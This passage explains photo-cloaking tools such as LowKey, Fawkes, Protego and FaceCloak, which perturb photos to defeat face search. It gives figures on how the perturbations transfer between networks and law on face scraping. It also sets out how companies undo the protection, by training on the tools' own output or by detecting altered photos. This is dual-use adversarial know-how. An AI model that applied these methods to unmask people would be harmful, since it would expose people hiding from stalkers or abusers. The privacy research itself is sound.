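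The Microsoft test had no distractors, because Azure updates its model on the gallery and needs a name for every photo. LowKey therefore also worked against a service that trains on the altered photos, although it was designed to defeat search. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found something similar when they trained a classification layer on top of a fixed network. LowKey and Fawkes 1.0 each made it misidentify at least 93% of a user's unaltered photos, compared with between 73% and 77% for nearest-neighbour search.

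Those last figures are far below the roughly 99% in the commercial tests, possibly because the network was unusually hard to fool. It came from the Fawkes software, whose creators had trained it adversarially. The figures also suggest that some of LowKey's lead in the table came from being compared with an early version of Fawkes, since version 1.0 appeared three months later. But LowKey transferred better than version 1.0 to newer networks. It worked on MagFace, a face network from March 2021 that Fawkes 1.0 could not fool, though it failed on a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

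The commercial tests assume that Ana has altered every photo of herself in the gallery, which few people could manage. In *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that tools for altering gallery photos depend on strong assumptions about how a recogniser builds its gallery and when people posted their pictures. They studied altered probes instead, partly for this reason.

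### What carries over from one network to another

To test how well perturbations transfer, Cherepanova and colleagues trained eight face networks, one for each combination of two internal designs (IR and ResNet), two depths (50 and 152 layers) and two training objectives (ArcFace's and CosFace's). CosFace applies its penalty to the cosine instead of the angle. They computed perturbations on each network and measured rank-50 accuracy on all eight.

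Without protection, every network found the right person about 97% of the time. The table gives averages of the 64 results with protection, and lower numbers mean better protection.

| Surrogate | On itself | On the three others of the same design | On the four of the other design |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR, 50 layers, ArcFace | 0.4% | 23.1% | 44.7% |
| IR, 50 layers, CosFace | 0.3% | 5.7% | 27.3% |
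| IR, 152 layers, ArcFace | 0.1% | 18.1% | 46.6% |
| IR, 152 layers, CosFace | 0.5% | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| ResNet, 50 layers, ArcFace | 0.9% | 18.3% | 35.4% |
| ResNet, 50 layers, CosFace | 0.2% | 16.3% | 38.6% |
| ResNet, 152 layers, ArcFace | 0.3% | 7.2% | 22.0% |
| ResNet, 152 layers, CosFace | 0.5% | 6.9% | 19.6% |

Whether the surrogate shared the recognition network's internal design made the biggest difference. On average, a network still recognised 12% of the people when the designs matched and 31% when they didn't. Deeper surrogates also worked better. With them, networks recognised 18% of the people on average, compared with 28% with the 50-layer surrogates.

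The paper concludes that perturbations transfer better between networks with the same training objective. This is true on average, but the effect is small. Between networks of different designs, average recognition accuracy was about 30% when the objectives matched and 32% when they didn't. An IR surrogate's own objective seems to have mattered more, since the two trained with CosFace did far better than the two trained with ArcFace. The ResNet surrogates showed no such pattern. The difference could be chance, since there was only one trained network of each kind.

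In the worst case, perturbations computed on a 50-layer IR network left 53.0% of the people recognisable to a 152-layer ResNet, even though they cut its rank-1 accuracy from 96.0% to 12.4%. Rank-1 accuracy alone would have hidden most of this failure.

### Using several surrogates at once

LowKey's remedy is to compute each perturbation on all four of the 152-layer networks together. A little geometry shows why this should help. Suppose the gradients of any two face networks have the same length and a cosine of 0.2, as in the toy recogniser whose weights agreed at 60% of the pixel values. Averaging the gradients of four networks keeps the part they share, while the parts peculiar to each network partly cancel out. The cosine between this average and the gradient of a fifth, unseen network is

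0.2 / √((1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4) ≈ 0.32.

The effect on the unseen network is therefore more than 1.5 times as large as with a single surrogate. Adding more surrogates soon helps less. Sixteen would give a cosine of 0.40, and no number could exceed √0.2, or about 0.45.

The surrogates also need to differ from one another. If the four had a cosine of 0.8 among themselves and still only 0.2 with the unseen network, averaging them would raise the latter only to 0.22. Chow, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*, tested this idea with a pool of eight networks. For each of the 28 possible pairs, they measured how much the two networks' recognition mistakes overlapped. The pair with the least overlap gave the best protection, over 20% stronger than a randomly chosen pair.

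In the LowKey tests, the four surrogates together brought rank-50 accuracy down to 5.5% or less on all eight networks. Four of those eight were the surrogates themselves, so the 50-layer networks are the better test. Accuracy on them averaged 3.2%, compared with about 8% to 29% when each surrogate was used alone. The best single surrogate, the IR network trained with CosFace, lowered accuracy slightly more than the ensemble did on the two 50-layer IR networks, but much less on the ResNet ones. Ana doesn't know which design a company uses, so she should prefer the ensemble.

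Even the 50-layer networks weren't very different from the surrogates. Each shared its design and objective with one of them, and all eight networks were trained on the same five million photos. The commercial results are more convincing evidence of transfer, because Amazon and Microsoft presumably used different designs and training data.

Protection was weaker on UMDFaces, a dataset of 367,000 photos without the million distractors, where the ensemble left between 4.5% and 15.1% of people recognisable at rank 50. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gallery.

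### Preparing for a recogniser that blurs

The blurred copies in the objective serve the same purpose as Oh and colleagues' vaccination in the 2017 game. Suppose a perturbation alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 8 levels across Ana's cheek. Blurring averages those pixels, so the changes cancel, restoring her original face. If the perturbation raises the whole cheek by 8 levels, blurring leaves the change almost untouched. The optimiser must also move the embedding of the blurred copy, so it has to find broader changes instead of relying on fine patterns.

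The team tested this by blurring photos before recognition. When they computed the perturbations without the blurred copies, the eight networks still found 65% to 79% of the people at rank 50. With the blurred copies, this fell to 3% to 10%. The recogniser's blur was weaker than the one in the objective, so the protection didn't depend on guessing the exact strength.

The case for blurring photos is stronger in face search than in the 2017 game, where blurring reduced the recogniser's accuracy on ordinary photos. On unaltered FaceScrub photos, blurring lowered rank-1 accuracy from about 96% to between 84% and 90%, but rank-50 accuracy stayed at about 97%. Investigators who check a list of fifty candidates could therefore blur every photo with almost no loss of accuracy.

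### Larger photos and more of them

The headline figures don't apply to full-size photos. In a smaller test with ten people, Amazon still found the right person 32.5% of the time at rank 50 and 11.0% at rank 1 with LowKey at full strength. Microsoft's rank-1 accuracy was 0.0%. A service's front end has to shrink a large photo more, which probably makes small differences between its cropping and LowKey's matter more. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues likewise found that LowKey worked best on images of 112 by 112 pixels, so Ana would be better protected if she shrank her photos first.

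The number of photos matters too. The ten people had an average of 17 gallery photos each, and limiting them to five brought Amazon's rank-50 accuracy down from 32.5% to 11%. These figures fit a simple model in which each altered photo independently has a 2.3% chance of giving Ana away:

1 − 0.977¹⁷ ≈ 0.33 and 1 − 0.977⁵ ≈ 0.11.

If the model held for larger numbers, someone with 100 altered photos online would be found about 90% of the time. Two measurements are weak evidence for this extrapolation, and the chances for photos of the same person are unlikely to be fully independent.

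Cherepanova and colleagues therefore advise people to upload new profile pictures less often, the opposite of Shan's advice to Fawkes users.

The user also can't make the changes much fainter without weakening the protection. When the team raised the weight of the penalty on visible changes from 0.05 to 0.08, Amazon's rank-50 accuracy rose from 2.4% to 17.2%, and Microsoft's rank-1 accuracy from 0.1% to 5.5%. The spots that LowKey leaves on the skin may be unavoidable. Its creators suspect there may be "no free lunch", meaning that nobody can fool the best face recognition systems without visible changes.

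### The services since 2021

Nobody appears to have published a later test of LowKey on a commercial service, and the Amazon system it fooled has probably been replaced. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) compared Amazon Rekognition's 2022 and 2024 results on the same set of photos. The 2024 results were more accurate, which suggests a new model.

The closest evidence comes from related tools. In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested photos altered by three of these tools on Amazon's service and Face++. Most still matched the originals. The researchers think updates to the services have fixed the weaknesses these tools once exploited.

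That explanation is hard to check. One of the three tools was Fawkes, at its middle setting, and Amazon already recognised most Fawkes users in 2021. Another was OPOM, which computes a single perturbation for all of a person's photos and did worst in the 2025 test. *OPOM* (2022) had reported significantly lower similarity scores on both services, using surrogates trained on three different datasets. But a lower average doesn't show that scores fell below the match threshold, so OPOM may never have worked on those services. LowKey was much more effective than either tool to begin with.

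The Microsoft test would now be difficult to repeat because Azure requires manual approval for its face recognition service, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Protego*. According to *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025), Amazon's service is open to anyone with an account, except police. Amazon suspended police use of its face comparison and search features in June 2020 and extended the ban indefinitely a year later. A researcher could repeat the Amazon test fairly easily, but good results wouldn't show that LowKey protects anyone from the systems police do use.

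## Why a later recogniser can undo protection given to earlier photos

Any test of Fawkes or LowKey on a commercial service covers only the network that the service runs that day. The company keeps the photos it has collected and can run a different network on them later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (ICLR 2022) conclude from this that nobody can escape large-scale face recognition by altering the photos they post. They also think the tools leave some people worse off, because someone who would have kept her photos offline may now post them, believing they are safe.

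### A game with many rounds

Researchers usually study this kind of data poisoning as a one-round game. Ana alters her photos and releases them under her name. The recogniser trains a model on them and then receives a new, unaltered photo of her. She wins if the model gives the wrong name and her altered photos look almost the same as the originals.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that the real contest continues after that. In each round of their version, Ana releases new photos, altered by whatever method she likes. The recogniser adds them to its collection and can retrain on any part of it. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but Ana can't change a photo already in the collection.

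Suppose a user protects her photos with one tool in 2021 and a better one every year after that. In 2024, the recogniser's developer finds a training method that resists the 2021 tool but none of the later ones. The developer can then train a model on her 2021 photos alone. Her face has hardly changed, so the model recognises her in a new picture. Improvements in her tools can't affect the result, because her later photos aren't used in training. The method keeps working for as long as she looks roughly the same.

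This is a retroactive countermeasure, and it has to succeed only once, against one old perturbation, whereas Ana's 2021 perturbation has to defeat every method invented for years afterwards. Carlini (2022), a co-author of the paper, makes this point in slides using logical quantifiers. Researchers have good evidence that every model has an adversarial example. Ana needs the quantifiers in the other order, with one example that works for every model, including models that don't exist yet.

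Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore deny that the two sides are in an arms race. In an arms race, a better defence restores lost protection, as a software company's security update does for all its customers, but Ana's new tool protects only her new photos.

How quickly a user's photos lose their protection depends on how often a working countermeasure appears. If the chance of one appearing is 20% each year, photos she protected in 2021 have about an 11% chance of still being protected after ten years (0.8¹⁰). If the yearly chance is 5%, they have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). The yearly chance can't be deduced from the game between protector and recogniser, so experiments are needed to estimate it.

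The order of moves reverses when Ana alters the photo that someone is trying to identify, or wears something that confuses a camera. The recogniser's operator then has to choose a network first, and she can adapt to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this favours her and exclude it from their argument. But the advantage lasts only for that one attempt. If she posts an altered photo under a pseudonym, a stranger can save it and try again with next year's face search. Wenger and colleagues also describe such tools as giving one-time protection, and point out that operators may expand the gallery with the photos people submit for searches.

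### Training a network on the tool's own output

A company can undo the protection without waiting for a better recognition method, because it has access to the protection tools. Fawkes and LowKey have to be public so that ordinary people can use them, which means the company can use them too. People protecting their photos have no such access to the company's recognition network.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran their experiments on FaceScrub's photos of 530 celebrities, with one celebrity playing the part of Ana in each run. They put 70% of everyone's photos in the gallery and altered all of Ana's gallery photos with one of the tools at its strongest setting. They searched the gallery with each of her remaining, unaltered photos and counted an error whenever the closest gallery photo showed someone else. They did this for 20 celebrities and averaged the results.

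The first network tested was WebFace, which the first version of Fawkes used as its surrogate. It made errors on 8% of the photos of unprotected people and on 55% to 77% of the photos of protected people, depending on the tool. Results varied widely between individuals. In the single example on *FaceCure*, the project's public code page, Fawkes 1.0 protected the actor Adam Sandler in 97% of his photos and LowKey protected him in 94%, both well above the tools' averages.

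To build a network that resists the tools, the researchers altered the photos of 265 of the celebrities with the first version of Fawkes. They also altered the photos of 150 of these people with LowKey and of 50 with Fawkes 1.0. They then trained WebFace to give the same name to the original and altered photos of each person, which it can do only by relying on features that the tools leave intact. Training took 500 steps of 32 photos each, which is very little for a network of this kind.

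They tested the new network on celebrities whose photos it had never seen in altered form. All three tools failed, and the network's error rate was no higher for protected people than for anyone else. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper, reports a rate of 5% to 8% for everyone. The result also held on a second collection, with 150 people, that the researchers hadn't used in training.

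A recogniser trained after photos have been altered only has to handle perturbations that are already fixed. This is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which engineers have to prepare for an opponent who will compute a new perturbation against the finished network. The difference weakens Ben Zhao's argument, made in defence of Fawkes, that adversarial training doesn't work against poisoning. The training may even happen by accident, because many people have both altered and unaltered photos online, and a network trained on both kinds under one name would learn to disregard the difference.

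Microsoft may have done this deliberately. In early 2021, the Fawkes team noticed that Microsoft's Azure had become resistant to the tool, but did not know why. Wenger writes in her doctoral dissertation, *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning* (2023), that the team later deduced that Microsoft had used the public Fawkes code to train against it. She does not report that Microsoft confirmed this. If the team is right, Fawkes's protection on that service lasted about six months.

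A recogniser may be able to undo the protection without training anything. *LowKey* and Fawkes are designed for searches in which only the stored photo is altered. *AuraMask* (2026), which develops protective filters that look like ordinary photo effects, found that the protection was weaker when both photos in a pair carried it. A company could therefore run Fawkes on the shop camera's picture of Ana before searching for it. In the one-number example, this would move the new picture from 0 towards 9, where her posted photos are. The company would have to guess which tool she used, and mixing several tools preserved more of the protection in the *AuraMask* tests.

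### Finding the altered photos

The same access lets a company train a detector for altered photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier to separate the altered and unaltered photos of 25 people, then tested it on 20 others. For both LowKey and Fawkes at full strength, it flagged 99.8% of the altered photos (recall), and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered (precision). At the lowest Fawkes setting, it still caught 98.4% of the altered photos.

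A detector trained only on photos altered by Fawkes also caught 99.8% of photos altered by LowKey, but a detector trained on LowKey photos missed more than half of the Fawkes photos.

The company can use a detector to discard Ana's altered photos and keep any unaltered ones. The company loses little if the detector sometimes discards an ordinary photo by mistake. Detection could also harm Ana directly, because the police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

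The test figures make the detector look more reliable for that second use than it would be, because half of the test photos were altered, while the share online is surely tiny. If one photo in a thousand were altered, then among a million photos the detector would flag 998 of the 1,000 altered ones. It would also wrongly flag about 0.2% of the other 999,000, or roughly 2,000 photos. Two thirds of the flagged photos would belong to people who had never used a tool, but a person with dozens of flagged photos would still stand out.

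### Waiting for a better network

Some operators of recognisers may know nothing about these tools and just upgrade their networks from time to time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an oblivious strategy, and they tested it by running the tools against seven networks of different ages.

Fawkes 1.0 produced a 100% error rate on its own surrogate model and worked on several older networks, but it failed on MagFace and on a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. LowKey failed only on the fine-tuned CLIP.

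Another experiment tested a user who had altered half of her photos with the first version of Fawkes and the other half with version 1.0. The recogniser used the same network that version 1.0 had used as its surrogate when altering the photos. Against this network, version 1.0 gave perfect protection when it was used on every photo, but with the mixture the recogniser's error rate was only 6%. The network still placed the older photos close to her real face, and a nearest-neighbour search needs only one such photo to identify her. This is the clearest evidence that a better tool can't protect photos that someone has already released.

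The evidence that time defeats the tools is weaker than the paper suggests. Fawkes 1.0 came out in April 2021, a month after MagFace and three months after CLIP, so its failures against them show that it transferred badly to networks that already existed. The first version of Fawkes is older than both, but it had already failed on networks that existed before its release. LowKey came out two months before MagFace and still worked against it.

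That leaves LowKey's failure on CLIP. OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues weren't aware of any face recognition system that used it. Without fine-tuning, it identified 83% of unaltered photos correctly, and LowKey raised its error rate from 17% to 29%. Fine-tuning on faces brought its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to the tools. The researchers recovered much of it by blending the two sets of weights:

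θ = 0.6 × θ(fine-tuned) + 0.4 × θ(original)

This version had an accuracy of 92% and an error rate of 16% against LowKey, so the tool still doubled the number of errors.

A company that upgrades to the most accurate network would therefore not always become more resistant. Of these versions of CLIP, it would have picked the one that LowKey could still fool. A company that knew about LowKey could have chosen the blend for its resistance, but then it would not be oblivious.

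The paper has a cleaner test of the effect of time, which uses ImageNet photos instead of faces. The researchers used PGD to perturb the photos against four well-known image classifiers from 2015 or earlier, all at once, with a budget of 16/255. The classifiers' five best guesses included the right label for 93% of the original photos and for none of the perturbed ones. The researchers then showed the perturbed photos to newer classifiers. The table gives some of the results, where "top 1" counts only the first guess and "top 5" the first five.

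| Classifier | Published | Top 1, original | Top 1, perturbed | Top 5, original | Top 5, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% | 93% | 36% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% | 95% | 58% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% | 98% | 79% |
| ECA-ResNet-101 | October 2019 | 81% | 34% | 96% | 66% |
| Vision transformer | October 2020 | 83% | 57% | 97% | 86% |

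The perturbations lose strength over five years, but unevenly. The 2019 network did worse than the 2018 one, whose makers had first trained it on far more photos. The vision transformer, which did best, has a very different design from the four original classifiers. Training data and design may therefore matter more than the date. The cause makes little difference to Ana if companies keep adopting larger networks with different designs.

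The paper describes the perturbations as "near-ineffective" on later models. This is roughly true for the top five guesses, but the perturbations reduced the accuracy of the vision transformer's first guess from 83% to 57%.

### Resistance without worse accuracy

Very few people use protective tools, so a company might hesitate to adopt a network that resists them if it makes more mistakes on everyone else. The fine-tuned CLIP was less accurate than MagFace, which identified 96.6% of unaltered photos.

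Radiya-Dixit and colleagues solve this by using two networks. If a person checks the results, as police usually do, the system can return one name from MagFace and another from the resistant network. Adding MagFace's own second-best match raises accuracy only from 96.6% to 96.8%. Adding the resistant network's match helps much more because that network makes different mistakes.

An automatic system can run MagFace first and use the resistant network only when MagFace finds no close match. The researchers set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of unaltered photos went through both networks. In the example with Bea, a new picture of Ana is at 0, her altered photos are at 9 and the nearest other person, Bea, is at 4. Bea is the best match but not a close one, so the system runs the second network and identifies Ana.

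Ana could get around this if Bea agreed to alter her own photos so that their embeddings land at 0. MagFace would then confidently identify Ana as Bea. But the company could check whether the matching photo has been altered and, if so, ignore it and use the resistant network. Ana and Bea would then have to fool the detector too, using photos they had already released, so the company has the last move in each exchange.

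### What the argument assumes

It is hard to fault the argument that Ana loses if a later method resists the old perturbation, but the argument depends on conditions that don't always hold.

A better network can undo the protection only if the company kept her photos. If the company had stored only the embeddings and deleted the image files, the network would have no images to process. Most companies have a reason to keep the files, however, because embeddings from different networks aren't comparable, and a company that changes its network has to process its whole gallery again. An ordinary upgrade would then undo the protection with no extra work.

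The company must also know whose photos they are, which is easy if Ana posts under her own name and harder if she doesn't. The decoy accounts that Shan and colleagues proposed interfere with this identification by attaching a false name to embeddings like hers. But a decoy is an altered photo of somebody else, and a network that resists the alteration will place its embedding near that person's other photos instead of near Ana's. The decoys therefore stop working at the same time as the rest of the protection.

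A later recogniser can undo the protection on an old photo only if the person's face hasn't changed too much since it was taken. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite work showing that a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise that person at 30. They don't discuss children, whose faces change much faster. Protection that lasts five or six years could therefore help a good deal for a child whose parents post photos of her.

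Finally, someone must find a countermeasure. For Fawkes and LowKey, the researchers found one that took 500 training steps. The paper extends its conclusion to "any poisoning strategy", but its experiments cover only three versions of two tools, which is too few to establish that. *Unlearnable Faces* describes a later and very different method, which plants a pattern that a network learns instead of the face. In the main test, with 25 people, this reduced a recogniser's accuracy from 72.8% to 6.8%, close to the 4% expected from random guessing. But the method assumes that the recogniser is trained from scratch on the collected photos, and many companies license a ready-made network instead.

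There are two better reasons to believe the general claim. One is that Ana's friends can still recognise her in her altered photos, so the photos must still contain the information that identifies her. A recogniser that used the same features as people do would find it. This suggests that a countermeasure exists for any perturbation too small to disguise her from her friends, though not that anyone will find it soon.

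The other reason is that most adults had photos online before the tools existed. A company can limit its collection to photos posted before 2020 and match new pictures against those. Even a perfect perturbation wouldn't help, because a single unaltered photo can be enough to identify someone. Wenger and colleagues mention that Clearview once identified someone from a photo that showed him only as a faint reflection in a mirror. This argument doesn't depend on assumptions about future technology, and it seems decisive for people with old photos online. It doesn't apply to someone who has never had a photo online.

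The general claim is therefore well supported if protection means keeping a face private for decades, but much less certain if a few months would be enough.

### Secret perturbations and temporary protection

Training against a tool works because the company's altered photos resemble Ana's. In a footnote, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider a tool that makes a secret random choice for each user, so that a network trained on other people's altered photos would learn nothing useful about Ana's. No tool did this at the time, and they consider designing one an open problem. They add that such a tool would still be vulnerable to a company that waits for a better network.

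Some evidence suggests that secrecy helps. After the change at Azure, Wenger and her colleagues computed new perturbations using a network that Microsoft had never seen, and these fooled the service. *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) studies a related task, making a picture unreadable to people while a chosen network can still process it. Each user has a private "key" network that differs from the others only in its random starting weights. An attacker who trained a model to restore pictures protected with one key couldn't restore those protected with another. But these perturbations can change the picture beyond recognition, whereas Ana's have to be nearly invisible.

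Ana's perturbation also has to work on networks she has never seen, which limits how much of it can be secret. It transfers because it exploits a weakness that many networks share. If every user's perturbation exploits the same weakness, a company can remove it by training its network on anyone's protected photos. Only the parts that differ between users would stay secret, and those probably contribute less to transfer. The detector trained on Fawkes photos also caught nearly all LowKey photos, which suggests that perturbations from separate tools can have a lot in common.

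The Fawkes team doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the paper, but Wenger concedes in her dissertation that the tools don't guarantee lasting protection. She still defends them because they make recognition more expensive, which may lead a company to pursue easier targets, and because they "were never meant to be permanent solutions", only to help until better technology or laws arrive. The ICLR commentary similarly supports legislation in the long run and a technical stopgap in the meantime. It also notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final conclusion.

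The cost argument is weak against a company with a large gallery. Wenger imagines a tool that adds $25 to the cost of each user but acknowledges that nobody has measured the real figure. A company pays only once to train against a public tool, and that training covers all of the tool's users, so the cost per user falls as more people use the tool. Cost matters more when the opponent is a stalker who depends on whatever a commercial search returns.

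Temporary protection can still be valuable. A woman hiding from a violent former partner benefits if a face search fails to find her this year, even if it succeeds in three years. But she can't know when the protection will end, and she can't withdraw the photos when it does. Apart from the risk of detection, people lose little by altering photos they would have posted anyway. The warning about false security applies to people who post only because of the tool, since doing so exposes them to every later recogniser. Nobody seems to have counted how many users do this.

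Researchers rarely measure how long protection lasts. Zhang and colleagues find in their 2026 survey that researchers still test most protective methods only against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all. They write that claims of protection "most often collapse" against opponents who know about the method, and they want future benchmarks to include a change of recogniser.

### The law on collecting faces

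Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation, not better perturbations. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has since prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban doesn't cover a search for images of one particular person. It also doesn't mention searching a database that a company finished building earlier. For those older databases, Europeans have to rely mainly on data protection law, which is hard to enforce abroad. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in September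 2024, the company replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the EU's data protection rules didn't apply to it. In 2021 Wenger told MIT Technology Review, in remarks reprinted by UChicago CS, that there would always be a gap between what the law accepts and what people want, and that tools like Fawkes fill it.

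## Protecting a person across many photos from face search and reverse image search

The EU's ban on untargeted scraping has not stopped PimEyes, a face search engine that anyone can use. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) reports that in October 2026, people in Germany could still pay €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day. A subscriber uploads one photo of a face and, seconds later, sees similar faces from around the web, each with a link to the page where PimEyes found it. Even if the results don't include a name, a stranger who photographed Ana on a train can use links to her running club and her employer to work out who she is and where to find her.

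Reverse image search finds copies of a picture or pictures that look like it. Suppose Ana uses the same holiday photo on her employer's staff page and, under a pseudonym, on a dating site. A reverse image search can connect the two pages even if the photo shows her from behind. A face search can connect them even if she used two different photos, as long as both show her face.

To stay hidden, Ana has to protect every photo she posts, and Fawkes and LowKey take half a minute or more per photo. Several newer tools compute one perturbation per person, usually called a mask, and add it to all of that person's photos. With these tools, Ana commits to one mask for a whole series of photos.

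### What the services hold and offer

On its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, PimEyes claims to search more than 10 billion images and make over 50 million index updates a day. It also gives an accuracy of 99.5% in one place and 98% in another, without defining either. More expensive plans allow 125 or unlimited searches a day, and subscribers can set between 10 and 500 alerts for new appearances of a face. The company presents alerts as a way to monitor one's own pictures, but a stalker could also set one for Ana's face and learn whenever PimEyes found a new photo of her.

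FaceCheck.ID offers a similar service. Its home page, *Reverse Image Search*, lists social media, news sites, blogs, videos, mugshots and sex-offender websites among the service's sources. The company sells search credits and an interface that lets other software run searches.

Clearview supplies face search to governments. *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's Czech article about Clearview and PimEyes, gives a figure of 60 billion faces, which is probably Clearview's, since PimEyes claims far fewer. Clearview is also testing a tool that, after matching a face, automatically researches the person's background and associates (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*). The tool can find possible addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

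Because PimEyes is open to the public, unlike Clearview, Ana can search it with an altered photo before she posts it and see whether it leads to her old pictures. This tests the altered photo only as a search query. To learn whether a stranger's snapshot of her would lead to the altered photo, she has to post the altered photo first and wait for PimEyes to index it.

### One texture for every pose

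Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCloak*, credit the earlier tool OPOM with showing that one mask can protect most photos of the same person. OPOM optimises each mask step by step. AdvCloak instead trains a network in advance to produce perturbations. The user runs the network on several of her photos and averages the resulting perturbations into one mask. This cut the time per mask from 2.81 seconds to 0.05 seconds, and the user can make the mask on her own computer.

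A shared mask can fail when a stranger searches with one of Ana's posted photos. In the one-number example, the probe is then at 9, right next to all her other altered photos.

Protego, a tool from the University of Hong Kong, tries to fix this. Its creators, Wang and colleagues, are not the group that developed MSPD. They store the perturbation as a flat texture, like an unfolded map of the face, on which each feature, such as the tip of the nose, always has the same position. For each photo, a ready-made network estimates which point of the face every pixel shows. The software then bends the texture to fit, so a change designed for the left cheek stays on the left cheek when Ana turns her head.

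To learn the texture, the software repeats these steps:

1. Pick four of Ana's photos at random and fit the current texture to each.
2. Run the altered photos through several surrogate networks and compute the loss described below.
3. Trace the gradient back through the fitting step to the texture, and move each texture value by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Cut back any value that exceeds the budget of 0.063, or about 16/255.

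For each surrogate, the part of the loss that provides protection is

−log det G + (1/n) Σᵢ cos(original i, altered i),

where n is the number of photos in the batch. The second term falls as each altered photo moves away from its original, much as in earlier tools. The first term is new. G is a table of the similarities between the altered photos' embeddings, and its determinant measures how widely they spread. For two photos whose embeddings have length 1 and cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c². If the photos are nearly alike, with a cosine of 0.9, it is 0.19 and the term adds 1.66 to the loss. If their embeddings are at right angles, the determinant is 1 and the term adds nothing.

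The texture must therefore make the network so sensitive that a slightly different smile produces a very different embedding. In the one-number example, Ana's posted photos might have embeddings of 9, −7 and 15 instead of all being at 9. Another penalty keeps the structural similarity between the original and altered photos at about 0.95 or higher on average.

Once the texture is ready, protecting a photo takes 93 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, which is quick enough for video. When the head turns in a video, a mask designed for front-facing photos can look like a faint second face.

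### How much of a person a search still finds

Wang and colleagues tested Protego on 20 celebrities from each of two photo collections, FaceScrub and LFW. They used 60% of each person's photos to learn the texture, and put these in the search database with another 20% that were not used for learning. They used the remaining 20% as probes. For a person with K photos in the database, the search returned the K most similar photos, and recall was the share of these that showed the right person. The recogniser's network was not among the nine surrogates.

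| Photos altered with Protego | Recall, FaceScrub | Recall, LFW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.68% | 70.09% |
| Only the probes, or only the database photos | at most 1.05% | at most 2.22% |
| Both | 18.09% | 20.00% |

The spreading term accounts for most of the result in the last row. Without it, recall on FaceScrub was 78.52%, which is worse than with no protection. A mask made without it gives Ana's photos something extra in common, which the network uses to find them. Fitting the texture to the pose contributed much less (recall was 20.51% without it) and mainly improves appearance.

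Two earlier tools that use one mask per person, OPOM and Chameleon (by Chow and colleagues), did worse than Protego when both the query photo and the database photos were masked. When the photos were also blurred, compressed or resized, recall was between 33% and 45% for OPOM and between 49% and 63% for Chameleon. Protego's recall hardly changed under the same treatments.

Wang and colleagues call the cases in the middle row unrealistic because a scraped database will contain some altered photos and a stranger may search with one. This is a fair criticism of earlier tests. But a snapshot taken on a train is never altered, so if all of Ana's photos in the database carry the texture, that row still describes a common threat. A single older, unaltered photo may be enough to identify her.

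Even a recall of 18% can give a searcher many photos of the right person. The actor Bradley Cooper had 92 photos in the database. At the average rate, about 17 of the 92 results for an altered photo of him would show him, compared with about 66 without protection. PimEyes displays each face it finds with a link, so a person scrolling through the results can pick out the right ones. In the paper's example, none of the first five results showed Cooper, but someone looking for a particular person will probably look past the first five.

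The protection also worked against other networks, though less well. When each of the ten networks in turn was the recogniser and the others were surrogates, recall fell to between a fifth and a half of its normal level. With only three surrogates, chosen because they make different mistakes, Protego cut recall from 98% to 34% on MagFace and from 82% to 20% on FaceNet. None of these tests used a live face search service.

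Protego also needs more photos than the phrase "a small number of facial images" suggests. The paper gives figures for four of the celebrities, and the software learned from 67 to 81 photos of each.

Wang and colleagues concede that fine-tuning a recogniser on altered photos could weaken the protection. They consider this impractical for a large search engine because somebody would have to label the photos by hand. That reason isn't convincing, because Protego's code is public and a company can use it to make its own labelled pairs, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with Fawkes and LowKey. Protego's published tests cover only routine image processing such as compression.

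### A mask from a single photo

Someone who avoids posting pictures of herself may not have 70 photos for the software to learn from, or may not want to send them to a server. FaceCloak, described in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026), needs only one photo. It computes the photo's embedding and passes that to an image generator, which draws eight synthetic pictures of the same face with different expressions, lighting, angles and clothes. The software then learns a mask that works on all eight.

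It searches a gallery for the photo least like Ana's and the one most like it. Over ten steps, it adjusts the mask to move the synthetic faces closer to the least similar photo and further from the most similar one. In the one-number example, with Bea at 4 and a stranger at 20, the mask would move Ana towards the stranger and away from Bea. She can add the finished mask to any later photo without sending another picture to anyone.

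Eight synthetic faces seem to be enough to learn a mask. In one series of tests, protection averaged 68.8% with two faces, 75.0% with eight, and between 75.6% and 76.6% with more. Masks learned from eight synthetic faces worked as well on unfamiliar networks as masks learned from eight real photos.

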